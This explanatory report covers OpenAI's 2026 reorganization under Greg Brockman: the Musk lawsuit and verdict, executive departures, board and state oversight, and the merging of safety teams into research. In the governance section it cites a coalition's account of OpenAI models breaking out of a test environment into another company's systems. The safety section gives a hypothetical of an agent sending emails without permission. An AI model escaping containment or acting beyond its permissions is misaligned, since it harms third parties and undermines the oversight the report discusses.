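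The evidence since then supports one part of OpenAI's case, that office workers and programmers can share the same underlying agent if it looks different to each group. A million non-programmers were using Codex before it had a friendlier version, and tens of millions of people used one of the two agents by the autumn.

It is less clear that casual conversation belongs in the same product. OpenAI still has a dedicated team for Chat, and Codex still keeps a separate history. In September and October, OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, for Work and Codex but not for Chat. In October, Chat instead got answers that combine text with pictures and interactive elements and can begin to appear while the model is still thinking. These changes matter much more to someone waiting for a quick answer than to someone whose agent will spend an hour on a spreadsheet.

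## What did Elon Musk's lawsuit have to do with it?

Musk's lawsuit probably had very little to do with OpenAI's reorganization. No known document says that the suit caused the change or determined its date. But when OpenAI announced the reorganization on 15 May 2026, Musk was asking a federal court to remove Brockman from the company's leadership. Three days later a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and it did not decide whether Brockman and Altman had betrayed OpenAI's mission.

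### What did Musk claim?

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its first five years. He first sued in a San Francisco state court in February 2024, then filed a federal case that August. The defendants in the federal trial were Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and its related companies, and Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Musk owned a competing AI company, xAI.

Musk's central claim was that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. A donor can create such a trust by giving money for a specific charitable purpose, and the charity has to use it for that purpose. A gift to a hospital for medical research creates a trust, for example, but a gift for the hospital's general purposes doesn't. Musk said he had given his money on the conditions that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and would make its technology open source, meaning free for others to use and modify. OpenAI replied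 that he had given the money for its general purposes.

On 15 January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial in an order reproduced in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). At that stage she had to read the evidence in the way most favorable to Musk, and she found a real dispute about whether he had set those conditions. She did not say who was right, but she ruled that Musk could sue as a donor even though he had sent his money through intermediaries.

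By late April, Musk's case against OpenAI had narrowed to two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to Fortune (2026). In the second, he alleged that the defendants had unfairly kept benefits they obtained at his expense. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI breach the trust.

### What did he want the court to do?

Musk changed his demands shortly before the trial. In January he had asked for more than $100 billion, and OpenAI understood that he wanted it for himself. On 7 April he said that any money should go to OpenAI's nonprofit, and he added demands that had little to do with money. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI lawsuits, compares the two versions, and Law360's *Plaintiff’s Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026) reproduces the second. By the time of the trial, Musk wanted the court to:

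- make the defendants give up as much as $134 billion, roughly 3,500 times what he had donated, because he was claiming their gains and not just his own money
- undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company
- remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and remove both Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit company
- take away the two men's personal financial benefits
- hold OpenAI permanently to its founding promises, with continuing authority over any product release, fundraising or deal that affected them

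OpenAI (2026) objected in a court filing that Musk was "sandbagging the defendants" with "extravagant new remedies" just before the trial. All the defendants denied wrongdoing.

### Where does 15 May fall in the trial?

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 April | Brockman temporarily takes over OpenAI's products |
| 7 April | Musk asks the court to remove Altman and Brockman |
| 27 April | Jury selection begins |
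| 28–30 April | Musk testifies |
| 4 May | Brockman testifies about his diary and his stake |
| 12 May | Altman testifies |
| 14 May | Both sides make their closing arguments |
| **15 May** | **OpenAI announces the reorganization** |
| 18 May | The jury deliberates and rejects Musk's claims |

The trial was nearly over when OpenAI announced the reorganization. The jurors had heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days, and Brockman had given his most awkward testimony a week and a half earlier. Some articles give the wrong date for jury selection, which can make it look as if the trial had not yet started.

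OpenAI announced Brockman's new role on Friday, 15 May, after the jury had heard all the evidence on whether he had done anything wrong but before it began deliberating. The trial generally met from Monday to Thursday, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026). Daily Journal's *Remedies phase in OpenAI charitable trust trial begins Monday* (2026) reported that jurors would start deliberating after the weekend, when the judge would also begin the remedies phase.

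### Brockman's diary

The most damaging evidence about Brockman came from private notes he wrote in 2017, which Musk's side called his diary. The notes are easier to understand if you know what the founders were arguing about at the time.

The founders had come to believe that advanced AI would need much more money than they could raise from donations. Brockman, Altman and Sutskever seemed to prefer adding a for-profit company, while Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla. In September Brockman thought that if they accepted Musk's terms, they would lose both their ability to choose and "the economics". He described the moment as their only chance to "get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

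So Brockman was thinking about his own wealth while deciding whether to accept Musk's terms. The context makes the question less strange but doesn't make it look much better, because OpenAI was a charity whose founding documents said it was not for anyone's private gain.

On 20 September Musk told the others to either leave and do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop paying until they made a firm commitment. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman told Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI board member who worked for Musk, that he would like to continue with it too.

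He sounds less enthusiastic in his November notes. After a conversation with Sutskever, he wrote that they really wanted a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a social mission. He added that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also predicted that Musk could correctly say that they had not been honest with him.

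Musk's lawyers read this as a plan to deceive him. One of them, Marc Toberoff, said OpenAI's leaders had made "knowingly false assurances", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. But Brockman may have been working out what he could honestly promise. He also wrote that it would be wrong, and "pretty morally bankrupt", to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. Musk later accused him of "stealing a charity", but in this entry Brockman was describing something he thought he shouldn't do.

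A few days later, under the heading "our plan", Brockman wrote that they were thinking about switching to a for-profit and that "it would be nice to be making the billions". He kept reassuring Musk until January 2018, but by then he said only that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit. OpenAI did not create its for-profit arm until March 2019, 16 months after the November notes and about a year after Musk left the board.

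The notes give good reason to suspect that Brockman didn't tell Musk everything he was thinking, but they don't show that he had already decided to convert OpenAI when he reassured Musk. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive. That was enough for a trial, but it was not a finding that Brockman had deceived anyone.

OpenAI's legal response focused more on what Musk had believed than on Brockman's motives. According to FindLaw's copy of the order, the company argued that the assurances were not false statements of fact and came after Musk had given most of his money. It also argued that he had not relied on them, because he testified that he suspected in 2017 that he was being "swindled" and stopped his quarterly $5 million donations.

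The dates of Musk's contributions partly support OpenAI. He gave just under $10 million of his roughly $38 million total after he left the board in February 2018. But he kept paying for OpenAI's offices until September 2020, which his side presented as evidence that the reassurances had worked.

### A stake worth nearly $30 billion

On 4 May Brockman told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had not invested any of his own money, according to AP's report in Newsday (2026). That would be about 3.5% of the company at the valuation from its March funding round. The amount is an estimate because OpenAI's shares don't trade on a public market. Askhoma's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*, a copy of Wired's report, gives a range of $20 billion to $30 billion.

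Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared Brockman's stake with the $1 billion figure in the diary. He asked why Brockman had not given the other $29 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Brockman defended the stake as the product of "blood, sweat, and tears" and testified that OpenAI's mission was his first priority.

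Founders of successful startups often become very rich without investing much cash, so Brockman's stake would be unremarkable at most technology companies, but it needed more explaining at one that began as a charity. Its size is weak evidence that he broke a legal duty. If OpenAI was allowed to create a for-profit company and pay people in shares, he could have become this rich without breaking one, and even a small stake would have been a problem if it wasn't.

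Brockman's testimony also revealed closer financial ties to Altman than was publicly known, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Co-Founder Has $30 Billion Stake, Deep Ties to Altman* (2026). Musk's lawyers could use these ties to question whether Brockman was an independent witness.

When Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims, Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America" by the end of the week. OpenAI's lawyers made the message public on 3 May, but Gonzalez Rogers kept it from the jury. Wired thought Musk's larger goal might be to damage the two men's reputations as well as to win. That seems plausible, but wanting revenge wouldn't make his complaint invalid.

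### How did the case end?

The verdict form had eight questions, the first of them about whether Musk had sued in time. On the day of the reorganization, MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict* (2026) noted that these first questions could cut the jury's work short. That happened on Monday 18 May, when the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had waited too long, according to NPR's report on Michigan Public (2026).

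The time limit was three years, Fortune (2026) reported. (In her January order, the judge had described a shorter limit of two years for unjust enrichment.) Musk filed the federal case in August 2024, so his main claim was too late if he had discovered the alleged breach, or should have discovered it, before August 2021. OpenAI could point to several earlier events:

- In August 2018, Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit company.
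- In March 2019, when OpenAI announced it, Musk asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in it.
- In July 2019, Microsoft publicly announced a $1 billion investment.
- In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he couldn't have known how far it had gone until 2023. Altman had told him that investors in the new company "should never expect a profit". The judge found no evidence that Altman told him the limit on their profits was above $250 billion, or that OpenAI had moved nearly all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. Musk's argument is serious, because a person can know that a charity has a for-profit arm without knowing how little is left in the charity. Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026) reported that the jurors still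 concluded he had enough information to sue years earlier.

Their verdict was only advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected it, but she accepted it immediately and said a substantial amount of evidence supported it. The claim against Microsoft failed along with the main one, and the remedies phase, which had begun that day, stopped.

### What did the verdict settle?

The verdict meant that Musk could not win these claims in this court, but it left open whether his donations created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman broke a promise to him, and whether OpenAI's for-profit structure is consistent with its mission. The jurors also did not decide on OpenAI's argument that Musk had himself behaved unfairly by trying to hire its employees for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

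Musk therefore misdescribed the verdict when he wrote that Altman and Brockman had certainly enriched themselves by stealing a charity and that "the only question is WHEN they did it" (The Decoder, 2026). The jury decided when he should have known about the alleged breach, which doesn't require that a breach took place. Nor did the jury clear OpenAI of abandoning its mission. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, accepted that the verdict left this question open, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*, though he described the case as the work of a competitor who had not got his way.

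The evidence also remained public. James Rubinowitz, a lawyer who teaches a course on AI in litigation, told the same outlet that OpenAI had won but that the worst documents about its governance were now permanently on record. No court has ruled on Brockman's notes, but people can still use them to judge how much to trust him.

### Did Musk appeal?

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The trial had covered only a few of his many claims, and Molo wanted to appeal without waiting for the rest of the case. The remaining claims included antitrust claims, which accuse OpenAI of competing illegally. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reports that in late May Musk's lawyers were preparing both an appeal and a possible second phase on the antitrust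 claims.

No appeals court appears to have ruled by early December 2026. If one does, the unusual use of an advisory jury could matter. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that such a verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The appeals judges would presumably focus on Gonzalez Rogers's own decision.

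A separate lawsuit, in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through a former xAI engineer, did reach the Ninth Circuit. A different judge, Rita Lin, dismissed that case on 15 June, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reported, and xAI appealed in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The case had nothing to do with the nonprofit or Brockman's position.

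### Did the lawsuit affect the reorganization?

The date is the best argument for a connection. If OpenAI had promoted Brockman before he testified, Molo could have asked him about it in front of the jury. That risk had passed by the evening of 14 May. OpenAI's lawyers may well have preferred to wait until then, but this is speculation, and it would explain only why OpenAI chose that week.

Other facts make a connection less likely. Brockman began standing in for Simo four days before Musk formally asked for his removal, and the company had planned to combine the products even earlier. The lawsuit was also about OpenAI's promises as a charity, which gave the company no particular reason to put the head of Codex in charge of ChatGPT.

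The lawsuit probably wasn't OpenAI's main concern, or it would have waited a little longer to make Brockman's role permanent. The court expected the trial to last until about 21 May, and he was already doing the job as a stand-in, so another week's delay would have done the company almost no harm. OpenAI may have wanted to act before Google's upcoming developer conference, or its leaders may have expected to win the case.

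The lawsuit is more plausibly connected to the planned share listing. OpenAI would have found it hard to sell shares while a court was considering whether to remove its chief executive and undo its structure. After the verdict, OpenAI remained on track for a very large listing, according to AP's report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It announced its confidential filing three weeks after the verdict. The verdict removed an obstacle to the listing, though OpenAI didn't say it had been waiting for the outcome.

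### The risk OpenAI took

OpenAI gave Brockman wider powers while Musk was asking a court to order Brockman's removal. The risk that he would be removed was real but probably small. The court would first have had to find that Musk sued in time and that Brockman had broken a legal duty. Gonzalez Rogers would then have had to choose removal over a milder remedy, and OpenAI would surely have appealed.

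If Musk had won everything he asked for, however, the consequences would have been severe. He wanted the court to remove both Brockman, who was now responsible for the products and the data centers, and Altman, the chief executive and the person most able to take over Brockman's work. Simo, the usual substitute, was on medical leave.

The decision has a reasonable defense. OpenAI denied that Brockman had done anything wrong, and freezing promotions whenever a competitor sued a company's executives would strongly encourage such lawsuits. But this doesn't explain why the announcement couldn't wait for the verdict. The verdict greatly reduced the risk, but a successful appeal on the time limit could reopen the questions the jury never answered, including whether Brockman should keep his job.

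## How far did Brockman's authority grow, and who can check it?

By November 2026, Brockman was in charge of almost everything between OpenAI's research and its customers: the products, the data centers that run them, the sales force and the company's communications. Altman kept research and is the only person who directly supervises Brockman. Several other bodies can limit what OpenAI does, but most of their powers concern safety or control of the company and would rarely affect an ordinary business decision.

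### After Simo

OpenAI announced on 9 July, the day it launched ChatGPT Work, that Simo was stepping down. *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that her illness had worsened during her leave and that she stayed on as a part-time adviser.

CNBC's unnamed sources said Brockman would keep the product teams, OpenAI would not hire a replacement for Simo, and he was now the company's second-in-command. Bloomberg, citing a memo from Simo, reported that Brockman would share her duties with Friar and Kwon. PYMNTS summarizes both reports, which are mostly compatible, since Brockman, Friar and Kwon had all been covering parts of her job since April. Brockman's daily work probably changed little in July, but he no longer had to expect Simo to return.

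### Lightcap, Dresser and control of sales

Lightcap announced on 11 August that he was leaving to "start something new". He had joined in 2018 and set up OpenAI's first finance, legal, human resources and partnership teams, according to Forlini's *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (2026). His departure added little directly to Brockman's authority, because Lightcap had been working on special projects since April and reported to Altman.

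Dresser's departure two days later mattered more. She ran sales and had taken over most of Lightcap's old duties as chief operating officer. Brockman then took on some of those duties, the reporter Hayden Field said in The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*, a podcast interview from August. Field thought he gained power because people kept changing jobs and then leaving, and he was there to take over their work, rather than because he had a master plan.

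Brockman himself called Dresser to tell her that her time at OpenAI was ending after only eight months, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*. He also announced the change publicly, and the quotation in the press release came from him rather than Altman, as Parekh (2026) noted in *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO*. The coverage in May had left it unclear whether Brockman had any authority over sales. By August he almost certainly did, since he told the head of sales she was leaving and introduced her successor.

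That successor, Dali Rajic of Wiz, took over the whole sales organization, according to *OpenAI swaps chief revenue officer amid executive departures* (Lazarus, 2026). Axios quoted Brockman as writing that Rajic would turn what OpenAI had learned into "repeatable execution". He presumably meant a way of selling that works across customers without a new plan for every deal.

### Who runs the data centers now?

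Brockman gave up some direct supervision of the data centers. Chris Malone, who had led their construction since March 2025, reported to him until OpenAI moved Malone under Sachin Katti, a vice president who took over the infrastructure group. In late August the company confirmed that Malone had left. Neither OpenAI nor Malone gave a reason.

TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* names three people who now share Malone's work:

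- Uday Ruddarraju leads the data center team.
- Brent Mayo runs the program that builds and delivers the sites.
- Spas Lazarov leads the engineering.

OpenAI also appointed a chief technology officer for computing capacity, whom it did not name, while reviving plans to lease entire data centers from other companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms its data centre chief left as it pivots to leasing* explains that leasing gives a company capacity somebody else has already financed, without the land, permits and power grid connections it would have to deal with if it built its own.

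This looks more like delegation than a loss of power. The infrastructure teams still answer to Brockman, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site that translated a TechCrunch report on the departures. The site also repeats Sottiaux's remark to TechCrunch that he liked to say everyone reports to Greg in the end.

### Communications

On 3 November OpenAI hired Jill Hazelbaker, the president of Uber, as chief corporate affairs officer. She would report to Brockman and start in early December. She had turned down the job in the spring, according to *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* (Forlini, 2026). The previous head of communications had left in January, so the company had gone ten months without a permanent one.

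OpenAI told Bloomberg that Jill Hazelbaker's position was new and broader than a normal communications job. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI hires Uber president Jill Hazelbaker to lead its communications* that it includes the company's reputation, brand, social media and partnerships.

### What stayed outside his control

| Area | Who leads it | Under Brockman? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Codex and the other products | Sottiaux, Turley, Alexander and Raji | Yes |
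| Data centers and chips | Katti | Yes |
| Sales | Rajic | Almost certainly |
| Communications | Hazelbaker | Yes |
| Security | Not named | Reportedly |
| Research, including safety research | Mark Chen | No |
| Finance | Friar | Unclear |
| Strategy and government relations | Kwon | Unclear |

In the podcast, Field said that OpenAI had four arms and that Brockman controlled all of them. Three of them match the product divisions he set up in May, but none of the four is research, so her description overstates his role.

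Safety went to Chen, the head of research, and security went to Brockman, according to a report by The Information that Intelligibberish summarizes in *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*. Safety work here deals mainly with what the models might do, while security presumably means protecting OpenAI's systems and secrets from intruders. Intelligibberish is a minor site, so its account deserves some caution, but it fits later reports that OpenAI merged safety into research.

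Brockman still has a lot of influence over research. He told reporters in July that he had been "very focused" the year before on computing power and on getting models built, Axios reported. His infrastructure teams supply the chips that researchers use. He can't tell Chen which experiments to run, but a late data center or a popular new product can reduce the number Chen can run.

### A cleanup or an exodus?

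People close to OpenAI gave Axios a flattering explanation for the summer's departures. One called Brockman "a founder in founder mode", Silicon Valley's term for a founder who gets involved in the details instead of leaving them to managers. He was meeting more customers and teams than ever. Another source called the departures a "long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership". Axios attributed the changes more to strategy than to the usual movement of talent between AI companies.

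Field's sources were more worried. Some, who study how technology companies go public, told her that leadership changes are normal before a listing, when a company may want to cut expensive salaries or bring in people investors know. But they found it unusual for so many executives to leave so quickly, because companies know how bad this looks and usually try to spread departures out.

The published counts of senior departures don't settle the question. TechRadar cites Business Insider's tally of 13 in 2026 by 21 August and counts Malone as the fourteenth. The Next Web counts seven senior people who left or were replaced between April and late August. The two outlets evidently define "senior" differently. Neither compares its number with a normal year at OpenAI or with similar companies.

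Of the individual cases, Dresser's fits the idea of a cleanup best, because Brockman told her to leave and had a replacement ready. But "underperforming" is debatable, because although OpenAI was far behind Anthropic in revenue, it reported 32% growth in business customers for July, her last full month. Malone's case partly fits, since OpenAI had moved him down a level before he left.

The explanation doesn't fit Simo, who was ill, and there is no public evidence that anyone pushed Lightcap out. Lightcap had lost his old job in April but said he believed in OpenAI "more than ever". OpenAI also lost several people from its safety teams that summer, which a drive to sell more to businesses would not explain.

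Money may have made it easier for employees to leave. OpenAI had recently let them sell some of their shares, and two former employees told Fortune that many people had made about $10 million each. Someone with that much money can afford to leave over a minor disagreement or because they are tired. The Next Web also noted that people often leave after an intense period of building, once they fully own their shares.

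Brockman's authority probably grew for more than one reason. He seems to have deliberately removed at least one executive, while others left for their own reasons, and he gained power in both cases.

### What Brockman said about it

Brockman answered the criticism on CNBC on Monday 17 August, four days after Dresser's departure became public. He said the exits were not unusual and that OpenAI got so much attention that "every departure gets scrutinized in a way that it doesn't otherwise". He also said that the company had had different leaders at different times, but "I'm a constant, Sam is a constant", and that this made the company stronger.

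He had a point about the attention, since few companies' heads of data centers make international news when they leave. But attention doesn't explain why a chief revenue officer lasted eight months, or why three of the company's best-known executives left within five weeks.

His remark about constants is only loosely true of OpenAI's recent history. Both men were briefly out of their jobs in 2023, and Brockman was on leave for part of 2024. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* less charitably called the remark a description of "two people accumulating what everyone else put down".

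TechRadar wrote that Brockman had denied Axios's account of a deliberate change in leadership to the Wall Street Journal. But the quotation it gives is the one from CNBC, in which he denies only that the departures were unusual. Brockman could believe they were not unusual and still have planned some of them.

### Who can overrule him?

| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, as chief executive | Overrule him or change his job | Depends on him to run the company day to day |
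| OpenAI Group's board | Remove him as president | Learns about the business largely from its executives |
| OpenAI Foundation | Replace the Group's directors | Shares most of its directors with the Group |
| Safety and Security Committee | Require safeguards or stop a release | Deals only with safety and security |
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Hold OpenAI to its 2025 commitments | Have no role in ordinary business decisions |

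In practice, Altman is the strongest check on Brockman because he can act immediately and for any reason, but he may be reluctant to. Field thinks Altman trusts Brockman largely because Brockman quit in protest when the board fired Altman, at a time when Altman couldn't tell who else was on his side. Evidence from the Musk trial showed that the two men also have close financial ties. Altman can still supervise Brockman well, but he is not very independent of him.

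Brockman still has no seat on the board. He chaired it until November 2023, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*. OpenAI did not list him among the Foundation's directors in June 2026. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the Group's board had the same members as the Foundation's except for one, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, so Brockman was not on it either. There is no sign that he has joined it since.

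Brockman's absence from the board is a modest safeguard, because he can't vote on his own job or plans. It also means he doesn't have a director's duties.

The Foundation can't dismiss Brockman directly, but it can replace the Group's directors, who can dismiss him. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize opposition to the restructuring, told Obsolete that having nearly the same people on both boards seriously weakened this power.

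To reduce the overlap between the two boards, Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings obtained a commitment that at least two of the Foundation's directors would not also serve on the Group's board by late October 2026, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). One has to be the chair of the safety committee, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter. The Foundation has since appointed a second, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with government experience, who can attend the Group's board meetings as an observer but can't vote. The rest of the Foundation's directors can still sit on both boards.

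### What can the safety committee stop?

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation but covers the whole company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Delaware's attorney general said the committee could stop a new product's release.

Suppose Brockman wants to release a new shopping agent. If the committee finds that strangers can trick the agent into revealing people's card details, it can require a fix or stop the release. If it objects only that the agent is too expensive or that he should have given the chips to another product, the decision remains his.

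OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also requires the Group's directors to "consider only the Mission" on safety and security, and not shareholders' financial interests. For example, if the directors were deciding whether the shopping agent is safe enough, they could not consider the Christmas sales that OpenAI would lose by waiting.

The rule is written for directors, so it apparently doesn't cover Brockman when he decides as president what to propose or how quickly to build it. He also told staff in December to judge the company mainly by its revenue. The board would therefore have to ignore its president's main measure of the company, revenue, when it makes a safety decision. That could work well if the directors hear about a problem in time, but they will hear about it later, or not at all, if the people who find it work for someone with a launch date to meet.

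### What can the two states do?

The attorneys general had leverage in 2025 because OpenAI wanted them not to oppose its restructuring. Fortune (2025) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he had won concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets and would not challenge the plan in court. OpenAI also promised Delaware that it would put safety ahead of shareholders and give the state advance notice of major governance changes, according to Mondaq, which publishes summaries by law firms.

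Promoting a president probably isn't a major change of that kind, because it affects who manages the company, not who controls it. Moving the safety committee into Brockman's organization probably would be one. Either state could presumably go to court if OpenAI broke its promises, but that would be slow and wouldn't help a product team that disagreed with Brockman about next month's launch.

### Has anyone used these powers?

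The board used its power against Brockman once, in November 2023, and the result lasted only a few days. According to Briefly, about 95% of employees signed a petition for him and Altman to return. Most of the directors who had voted against Altman then lost their seats. The current directors have more formal powers than the old ones, but what happened in 2023 may make them reluctant to use those powers.

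Accounts of Brockman's rise in 2026 don't describe Altman, the board or either state overruling him. This is fairly weak evidence that he went unchecked, because a chief executive who changes his deputy's mind in a private conversation leaves no public record.

By contrast, outsiders have watched the safety committee closely. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, argued in November 2025 that how OpenAI used the new structure might matter more than its legal terms. Its next assessment, Not For Private Gain (2026), said the arrangement faced its "most significant test yet" in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. The coalition also wrote that the committee "supposedly" had a right to approve the company's actions, which suggests doubts about how this worked in practice.

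When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. He was judging OpenAI's record up to 2025, and the committee could prove him wrong by stopping something important.

### The staff

OpenAI's employees have no formal power over Brockman, but they made him back down in 2026 after objecting to his $25 million political donation. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the dispute using internal Slack messages. The dispute was under way by 1 June, about two weeks after the reorganization.

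Brockman's standing with the staff was weaker than his growing responsibilities suggest, and it had changed since 2023, when almost all of them asked for him to return. Employees have some leverage because OpenAI would struggle to replace its best researchers and engineers. But they are more likely to unite over politics than over which product gets more chips.

### Is it a good idea to give one person this much power?

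Brockman could already settle disputes between the product teams and the people who supply their chips. Now that he also controls sales, he can settle disputes over what to promise customers. Suppose a bank wants to give an agent to 20,000 employees by January but will sign only if OpenAI guarantees that the agent won't slow down. Rajic's team wants the contract, Turley's has to add the controls the bank needs, and Katti's has to find the chips. A year earlier, these questions would have gone to executives with different bosses, and Altman might have had to decide. Now Brockman can approve the deal in a single meeting, and he is clearly responsible if the agent later slows down.

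Parekh made a similar case from an investor's point of view. He argued that OpenAI was turning from a research lab with celebrity executives into "an operating company with one operator", and that fewer layers of management would mean quicker decisions and fewer large salaries.

Some of Brockman's duties conflict. If he oversees security as reported, a security team that wants to delay a launch has to persuade the person responsible for it. His sales team's forecasts also help justify the data centers he wants to build. Hazelbaker may have to explain his mistakes to the public while working for him, although communications chiefs at many companies have the same problem. In August, before he hired her, Brockman publicly admitted one mistake when he wrote that OpenAI had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models.

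Field expected a more ordinary problem, that Brockman would try to please everyone and fail. Health, personal finance and business software handle people's data very differently and compete for the same money and chips.

Brockman's record as a manager is mixed. OpenAI relieved him of most of his management duties in 2019, when Altman became chief executive, according to InternetUA's translation. The translation also cites Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which credits him with important work on GPT-4 but says he stirred up competition inside the company before the crisis of 2023. While he was on leave in 2024, Palazzolo and Efrati wrote in The Information that his return would test whether he could coexist with Altman. They evidently could, but OpenAI now has much more to lose if they fall out.

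OpenAI would also find him hard to replace. Simo was the obvious substitute in May, and Lightcap knew the business side better than almost anyone, but both have given up their jobs. Sottiaux, Rajic and Katti could each keep their own part of the company running for a while, but none of them has run all three, and Rajic had been at OpenAI for less than four months by early December. The Next Web pointed out that a company that sells shares normally has to tell investors if it depends heavily on particular people, so OpenAI will probably have to address this in its prospectus.

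## What did the reorganization mean for safety work?

As far as anyone has reported, the May reorganization did not move any of OpenAI's safety teams. The company reorganized them separately in July, putting safety and research under one executive, and several senior safety staff left that summer. The product plan affected safety work mainly by making it harder, because Brockman wanted to give everyone an agent, and an agent that makes a mistake can do harm before anyone has checked its work.

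### Where did the safety teams report in May?

Brockman doesn't mention safety in the published passages of his memo, and none of his four divisions is responsible for it. Reporters quoted only parts of the memo, so he may have discussed safety in the rest, but they would probably have reported a new safety structure.

The main safety group, Safety Systems, was not part of the product organization. Altman kept it under his own supervision when he hired Simo in 2025, and he later reportedly handed safety to Mark Chen, the head of research. Either Altman or Chen, rather than Brockman, was in charge of safety on 15 May.

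Johannes Heidecke had led Safety Systems since 2024. His work covered the alignment of OpenAI's models and the systems that score a model's answers against written rules during training. It also covered "preparedness" tests, which check whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack.

In early 2026, about three months before the product reorganization, OpenAI closed a smaller team called mission alignment. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote the company's stated mission, and moved its seven employees to other teams when it closed the team. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

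### Why did OpenAI put safety under research?

On 10 July, the day after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, Zeff reported in Wired that the safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and head of alignment. Her title changed to vice president of research and safety. Heidecke was leaving, and Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese. That same week, OpenAI said Brockman would take on "go-to-market" strategy, or how it sells its products, but he got no formal role in safety.

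Chen gave his reasons in a memo that Zeff saw. He wrote that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them sooner, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He also told Wired that safety work should influence decisions about models, products and launches earlier and more directly.

Suppose safety testers discover two weeks before launch that a new agent sometimes sends emails without permission. By then the model is finished, so they can do little except add a filter or argue for a delay. If they had worked with the researchers for months, they might have noticed the behavior early enough to train it out.

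Critics object that a safety team inside research has less independence, and less power to delay or block a product, than one that reports separately, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. In this example, if the testers and the researchers still disagreed, the testers would have to persuade Glaese, who also helps lead the research that produced the model.

Working closely with researchers probably helps safety staff find and fix problems, but independence matters most when they want to stop something. Safety staff weren't very independent under the old arrangement either, because Altman and Chen also wanted to release models. The new arrangement mostly adds a layer of management between the head of Safety Systems and top executives. The board's safety committee remains outside this management chain and can still stop a release.

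Glaese was also a researcher on the original Codex team, so she knows more than most safety executives about how agents behave. But Codex is at the center of Brockman's plan, and having helped create it could make her either a better or a worse judge of its risks.

### Who left?

Four senior people who worked on safety or ethics left or announced their departure between July and mid-August:

- **Johannes Heidecke**, the head of Safety Systems, had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst.
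- **Joshua Achiam**, the chief futurist, had spent nine years researching safety.
- **Sandhini Agarwal** had previously led safety teams at the company.
- **Chloé Bakalar**, the head of ethics, had been there for less than a year.

Neither Wired nor Axios gives an individual reason for any of these departures. Heidecke left after OpenAI had started merging safety with research, so he may have objected to the change or lost part of his job to it. He may also have wanted to leave after five years. Achiam had lost his team in February, well before Brockman took over the products.

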